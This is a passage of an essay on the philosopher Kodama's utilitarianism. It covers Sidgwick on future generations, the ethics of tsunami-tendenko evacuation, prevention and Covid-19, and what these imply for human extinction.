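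That exception can be large. If humanity faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years, so the expected value of helping people living then would shrink almost as much as under a pure discount rate of 1 per cent. But a pure discount would apply however safe the world became, whereas people can reduce the risk of extinction, so Sidgwick's exception gives utilitarians a reason to reduce it. Kodama's slides leave out the passage on posterity, though Kodama, a historian of utilitarianism, very likely knows it.

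Sidgwick also held the total view. He argued that a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. Assuming that human happiness is worth more than that of other animals, he called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime in utilitarian terms. He did not conclude that any individual must have children, since enough other people would. In *Utilitarianism*, part of a critique of pro-natalism, John Q (2026) criticises this view and traces the point where utilitarianism "all went wrong" to Sidgwick.

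It is harder to tell whether Kodama agrees with Sidgwick about this. Eguchi praises the 2012 book for stressing the greatest total happiness, but also observes that it does not discuss the choice between total and average. These remarks are compatible, because whatever raises the total also raises the average if the number of people stays the same. An author can therefore recommend the greatest total without choosing between the two. The dilemmas in the 2011 lecture are about which existing people to save or help. At the end of the lecture, Kodama names population planning as one of the frontiers of ethics, but does not discuss it.

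Kodama's main application of utilitarianism fits the same pattern. In *An examination of the controversy between utilitarianism and intuitionism*, the final report on a project he led from 2009 to 2011, Kodama (2011) names public health ethics as an area where utilitarianism can play an especially important role. Public health officials mostly try to keep existing people well, and they can do that without deciding whether the world would be better with more people in it.

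The 2011 lecture includes a version of utilitarianism on which extinction might be no loss. The former prime minister Naoto Kan had called for a "society of minimum unhappiness", and Kodama notes that this could count as negative utilitarianism, which aims to reduce suffering instead of increasing happiness. If only suffering matters, a painless end to humanity would prevent all future suffering and take away nothing of value. Kodama does not endorse this view, but it shows that a utilitarian can be fully impartial and still reject Parfit's conclusion.

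The total view does have strong arguments behind it. In *Weighing lives*, Broome (2004) challenges the common intuition that adding people to the world is ethically neutral. Suppose a couple could have a daughter with a well-being of 5 or, by moving house first, the same daughter with a well-being of 8. If adding her at either level leaves the world exactly as good as it was without her, the two outcomes must be equally good, even though she is better off at 8. This is a serious problem for simple neutrality, but it does not prove the total view, because one could hold that a new life improves the world only above some fairly high level of well-being.

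Longtermists who want to prevent extinction must also assume that future lives will be good on the whole. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would the End of the World really be so Bad?* distinguishes catastrophe as a huge change from catastrophe as something bad. The end of sentient life would be terrible for most of those alive at the time. But on the total view, the absence of later lives would be a gain if those lives would have contained more misery than happiness.

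A further premise is about small probabilities. Suppose a donor can either save one child from malaria for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. With 80 trillion lives at stake, the reduction is worth 80 expected lives, so a strict utilitarian should choose it, though it will almost certainly make no difference. The arithmetic on Kodama's slide covers numbers of deaths, not chances of preventing them. A person could agree that a million deaths are a million times as bad as one and still refuse to give up saving a child for a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction.

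Finally, longtermism requires that people be able to affect the far future in ways they can foresee. In the passage Kodama quotes from Sidgwick, the duty to pursue the good as a whole extends only as far as one's efforts can achieve it. A follower of Sidgwick might therefore care equally about present and future people and still spend the money on malaria nets. The strongest case for longtermism here is preventing an extinction that could happen within the next few decades, because people now alive could do something about it.

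## What does Kodama's work on disasters and prevention imply for global catastrophes?

Kodama's work on disasters supports planning for a global catastrophe well in advance and distrusting first reactions to it. It does not settle whether human extinction would be worse than a disaster with survivors. His most detailed argument is about *tsunami-tendenko*, a rule from north-eastern Japan that tells people to flee a tsunami at once without stopping to help anyone, even family. People developed the rule after surviving earlier tsunamis, but an extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

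### Where the rule comes from

*Tendenko* is a dialect word meaning roughly "go separately". Kodama explains its history in *Tsunami-tendenko and morality in disaster situations*, the manuscript of *Tsunami-tendenko and morality in disasters* (2013), which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed in 2015. The phrase became well known through the tsunami historian Fumio Yamashita. His grandmother died in the 1896 tsunami because she spent time trying to save her infant daughter. When another tsunami came in 1933, his father ran and left his family behind, and nine-year-old Fumio climbed a snowy hill alone and barefoot. Yamashita told the story to warn against *tomo-daore*, in which a rescuer dies along with the victim.

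The rule drew national attention after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. In Kamaishi, a city of 40,000, about 1,200 residents died or went missing, yet almost all of the 2,900 elementary and junior high school pupils survived. In 2005, their schools had begun a disaster education programme that taught tendenko extensively. Some schools elsewhere had a policy of handing pupils over to their parents, and many of those children died because the parents went to find other relatives before evacuating.

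Kodama cites a government report that more than 40 per cent of the tsunami's survivors did not leave immediately because they were looking for relatives or went home first. He thinks most of the dead probably did the same. The success in Kamaishi is striking, but it does not isolate the rule's effect, since schoolchildren can run uphill faster than many of the city's older residents.

### Is it selfish to run?

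After the disaster, a mayor wondered whether it was right to teach children to run when they had a bedridden grandmother at home. Oikawa (2017), in *Receptivity to the Concept of “Tsunami-tendenko”*, reports that researchers feared this reaction, because people who take tsunami-tendenko literally may find it selfish and heartless.

Kodama answers with a comparison to the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each gets three years in prison, and if both confess, each gets ten. If only one confesses, that suspect gets one year and the other gets fifteen. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve ten years instead of three. In what Kodama calls the tsunami dilemma, two relatives are in different places when a tsunami is coming:

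| | B runs | B searches for A |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs** | Both likely to survive | A likely to survive, B likely to die |
| **A searches for B** | B likely to survive, A likely to die | Both likely to die |

The relatives end up worse off because they care about each other, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whose self-interest prevents them from cooperating. Someone who runs may therefore be acting out of concern for others, and two relatives who both run are cooperating, which requires them to trust each other. Pupils in Kamaishi repeatedly told their parents that they would evacuate without fail and that nobody should come looking for them. Teachers asked the parents to keep discussing it with their children until the parents were certain the children would go.

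In Kodama's table, searching never helps anyone, so it is hard to see why a well-informed person would be tempted to search. In *The Logic of Tsunami-Tendenko*, Kimura (2025) instead treats the choice as an "altruist's dilemma", in which two people who put each other first both end up worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that each relative has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if both run, and that searching lowers the searcher's chance by 50 percentage points and raises the other's by 5.

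| | A's chance | B's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run | 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Only A searches | 40% | 95% | 1.35 |
| Both search | 45% | 45% | 0.9 |

If A cares only about B, A will search, because searching adds 5 points to B's chance of survival whatever B does. But if B reasons the same way, they halve each other's chances. Kimura, whose paper *The logic of tsunami-tendenko* (2026) has since appeared in *Rationality and Society*, recommends "super-rationality". Each person assumes that the other will reason the same way, and so picks the action that is best if both take it, which here is running.

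Kodama calls his justification of tendenko indirect utilitarianism. When individuals try to save their own lives, the group saves as many lives as possible. This resembles Hare's two-level theory, with tendenko as the simple rule.

### People who cannot flee alone

The illustrative numbers would change if one relative could not walk, because someone with no chance of escaping alone might gain far more than 5 points from a rescuer. Kodama therefore distinguishes three situations.

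Tendenko works best when people do not know whether their relatives are safe but know that those relatives can evacuate by themselves. It is harder to follow when the relatives cannot evacuate alone, although a rescue worker may already have reached them. It is hardest when someone knows that a relative is in danger and cannot escape. A volunteer firefighter who had lost teammates while they were helping a bedridden woman said that following tendenko was not humanly possible.

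Kodama exempts firefighters, police officers and other rescue professionals from the rule of running, because they are trained to limit the danger to themselves and everyone is better off if ordinary people can rely on them. For everyone else, he would "dare to suggest" that running is the right policy even in the hardest case. He accepts that few people would blame a parent who died trying to save a child, but argues that people can follow the rule, since Yamashita's father did. He wants communities to use education to overcome the psychological barriers to following it, and to plan ahead for residents who cannot evacuate alone.

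His argument is weakest in this last situation. Much of the case for running is that people don't know whether a search will help anyone, but a parent who can hear a child calling from upstairs does know. A defender could answer that frightened people misjudge how much time they have, and that if the rule allowed exceptions, too many families would think they qualified.

Early responses to the paper were favourable. Oakley (2015), in *Can self-preservation be virtuous in disaster situations?*, called Kodama's paper a strong defence of the rule as an evacuation policy. *Tsunami-tendenko and morality in disasters* (2015), a commentary with the same title as the paper, agreed that tendenko should be the basic principle of evacuation and that everyone, including children, should learn it.

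### Saving the most people or making sure someone survives

In *Tsunami-tendenko follows the antiextinction principle, not utilitarianism* (2025), Susumu Cato, a University of Tokyo professor whose research includes population ethics, and Ken Oshitani accept the tendenko rule but reject Kodama's justification for it. They argue that saving the most lives is a different aim from minimising the risk of tomo-daore, and that utilitarians do not always have reason to prefer tendenko to mutual help. They base the rule instead on an "antiextinction principle", which gives priority to avoiding catastrophic outcomes and so helps a community to continue.

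The two aims can conflict. In an invented example, two sisters can run separately, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of surviving, or help each other along the same road, with a 65 per cent chance that both survive and a 35 per cent chance that both die.

| | Both survive | One survives | Both die | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run separately | 36% | 48% | 16% | 1.2 |
| Stay together | 65% | 0% | 35% | 1.3 |

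A utilitarian who counts only the sisters' lives would tell them to stay together. The antiextinction principle favours running separately, because that more than halves the chance that both die.

Cato and Oshitani are right that utilitarian support for the rule depends on the probabilities. Kodama can accept this, since he claims that searching led to deaths in real tsunamis, where running serves both aims. In the example, following the antiextinction principle means giving up a tenth of an expected life to make it more likely that someone survives. That may be worthwhile for a village with a way of life to preserve, but less clearly for two sisters who only want each other to live. Kodama's publication list, updated in January 2026, includes no paper presented as a reply.

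### What the ethics of prevention is about

Kodama was interested in prevention before he worked on tsunamis. In *公衆衛生の倫理学(Public Health Ethics)とは何か* ("What is public health ethics?", 2006), he surveyed a field that British and American scholars were still trying to establish. A September 2005 search of a Georgetown University bioethics database for the exact phrase "public health ethics" returned only 20 works. *The Ethics of Prevention* (2023) extends the subject to accidents, crime and disasters. Participants in a February 2018 workshop on prevention had already discussed public health alongside policing. Critics later held a review session on Kodama's book, and his response appeared in 2024 as a Toyota Technological Institute discussion paper.

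Kyoto University's list gives the titles of the book and the response but not their arguments. Still, measures in all four fields, such as vaccines, crash barriers, street lights and sea walls, cost money now to prevent harm that might never have happened. When they work, nobody can identify the people they saved, whereas a surgeon's patients know who helped them.

That difference helps explain why people undervalue prevention. In the tendenko manuscript, Kodama discusses the "rule of rescue", the strong urge to save someone whose death is imminent, whatever the sacrifice. Kodama treats this urge as an obstacle to fleeing, but it can also distort budgets. Suppose a town can pay either for a helicopter to save one trapped hiker or for a barrier that will save three drivers over the next decade. The barrier would save more lives, but the town may choose the helicopter because it knows who the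 hiker is and can't know which drivers the barrier would save.

Prevention also restricts people who have not yet harmed anyone. Kodama has often used smoking to examine this problem, and in 2024 he published a guide to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill held that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, which would allow a ban on smoking in a crowded restaurant but not in an empty flat. Kodama basically accepts "soft" paternalism, which protects people who cannot judge for themselves, such as children. He thinks "hard" paternalism, which protects competent adults from their own choices, is difficult to justify.

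### Covid-19 and the later talks

The pandemic raised both problems at once, since governments had to limit liberty and hospitals had to decide whom to treat. In 2022 Kodama published a book on the pandemic and was lead author of a paper on Japan's response. He followed these with an article on ethical challenges from a Japanese perspective (Kodama (2023)). His talks covered quarantine, the allocation of intensive care and health workers' attitudes to vaccination. His answers to these questions can't be inferred from the titles.

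The argument for tendenko is relevant to voluntary compliance. In Japan's first state of emergency, in spring 2020, governors could ask residents to stay at home but could not fine them for going out. Such a request works better if people trust their neighbours to comply, just as parents in Kamaishi had to trust their children to run. The comparison is limited, however, because someone who flees a tsunami protects themselves, whereas a healthy 20-year-old who stayed at home in 2020 did so mostly for other people.

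It is harder to decide who should get scarce care. If one patient needs a ventilator for twenty days and two others need it for ten days each, a utilitarian who aims to save the most lives will treat the two. Such a rule can disadvantage disabled people if they tend to need longer treatment. Nozaki (2023), in *新型コロナウイルスと倫理* ("The novel coronavirus and ethics"), complains that Japanese books on the ethics of Covid-19 seem to ignore disabled people. Nozaki also doubts that ethics has any place in emergency responses. Kodama's work on tsunamis suggests a reply, that people should do the moral thinking before the emergency. But Nozaki's complaint still has force, because a bedridden grandmother is safe only if somebody has made a plan for her.

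Kodama has continued to work on emergencies. In September 2021 he gave two public lectures titled *災害の倫理* ("The ethics of disasters"), one on safety and liberty and the other on emergencies and resource allocation. He gave a talk on social crises in December 2024. In March 2025 he spoke about disaster prevention from the standpoint of the ethics of prevention, and then about the philosophy and ethics of crises at a conference on resilient health care.

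### How far the arguments apply to extinction

Kodama's tendenko manuscript does not mention human extinction, so any application to extinction is the reader's interpretation. The argument that applies most directly is his claim that tsunamis are so exceptional that our psychological responses may not be the best guide to action. A disaster that has never happened is even more exceptional. Advance agreement also matters, because a family cannot hold a meeting after the siren sounds, and governments would struggle to negotiate how to share vaccines once an engineered virus was already spreading.

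The way people discovered tendenko is much less helpful for dealing with extinction risks. Yamashita's family learned from a death in 1896 and an escape in 1933, and Kamaishi's schools could teach the lesson before 2011. Governments likewise gained evidence from Covid-19 about what to do in the next pandemic. Since extinction can happen only once, people must learn about it from smaller disasters and near misses, which may be poor models for an event that kills everyone.

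Outside help would also disappear in a global catastrophe. Kodama's rule is easier to accept when firefighters may reach those who cannot run and the rest of the country can feed and house the survivors. Yasuda and Inaba, who write about rare, very large disasters such as caldera eruptions, say that even the broadest "insurance principle" does not cover those that threaten extinction. Insurance works when many people pay a little and the lucky compensate the unlucky, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or be compensated.

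An isolated refuge is a global counterpart to running separately, because it could keep a few people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else. Suppose a government must choose between a refuge that would save 1,000 people in such a disaster, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and protective equipment that would save 10,000 people in a pandemic with a one-in-ten chance. If we count only people alive now, the refuge saves one expected life and the equipment saves 1,000. The antiextinction principle, if it applies to humanity as a whole, favours the refuge. So does the total view, provided the refuge gives humanity a reasonable chance of a long and happy future.

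Kodama's argument about tendenko doesn't settle which of these answers is right, because it concerns only the people in the tsunami's path. Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, describe the underlying disagreement. On "equivalence" views, there is no important moral difference between a catastrophe that ends humanity and one that does not, apart from the harm to its victims. On "further-loss" views, extinction involves an additional loss, such as all the lives that would have followed. They also discuss "pro-extinctionist" views, on which the end of humanity would be good. Someone who holds either an equivalence or a further-loss view could accept everything Kodama writes about tsunamis.

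Trust is harder to establish between rival states than within a family. Parents and children want each other to survive, so a sincere promise to run may be enough. Two hostile nuclear powers are closer to the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. Each might gain by keeping its weapons while the other disarmed, so they would need inspections as well as promises.

Preventing extinction could also threaten liberty. Extinction is the extreme case of harm to others, so Mill's harm principle would allow a government to restrict a laboratory that was making dangerous viruses. But while a tsunami warning ends within hours or days and a pandemic eventually subsides, the danger from engineered viruses has no obvious end, so emergency powers that governments adopted to prevent extinction might never lapse. In the worst case, these powers could help create an inescapable dystopia, which Ord also counts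 as an existential catastrophe.
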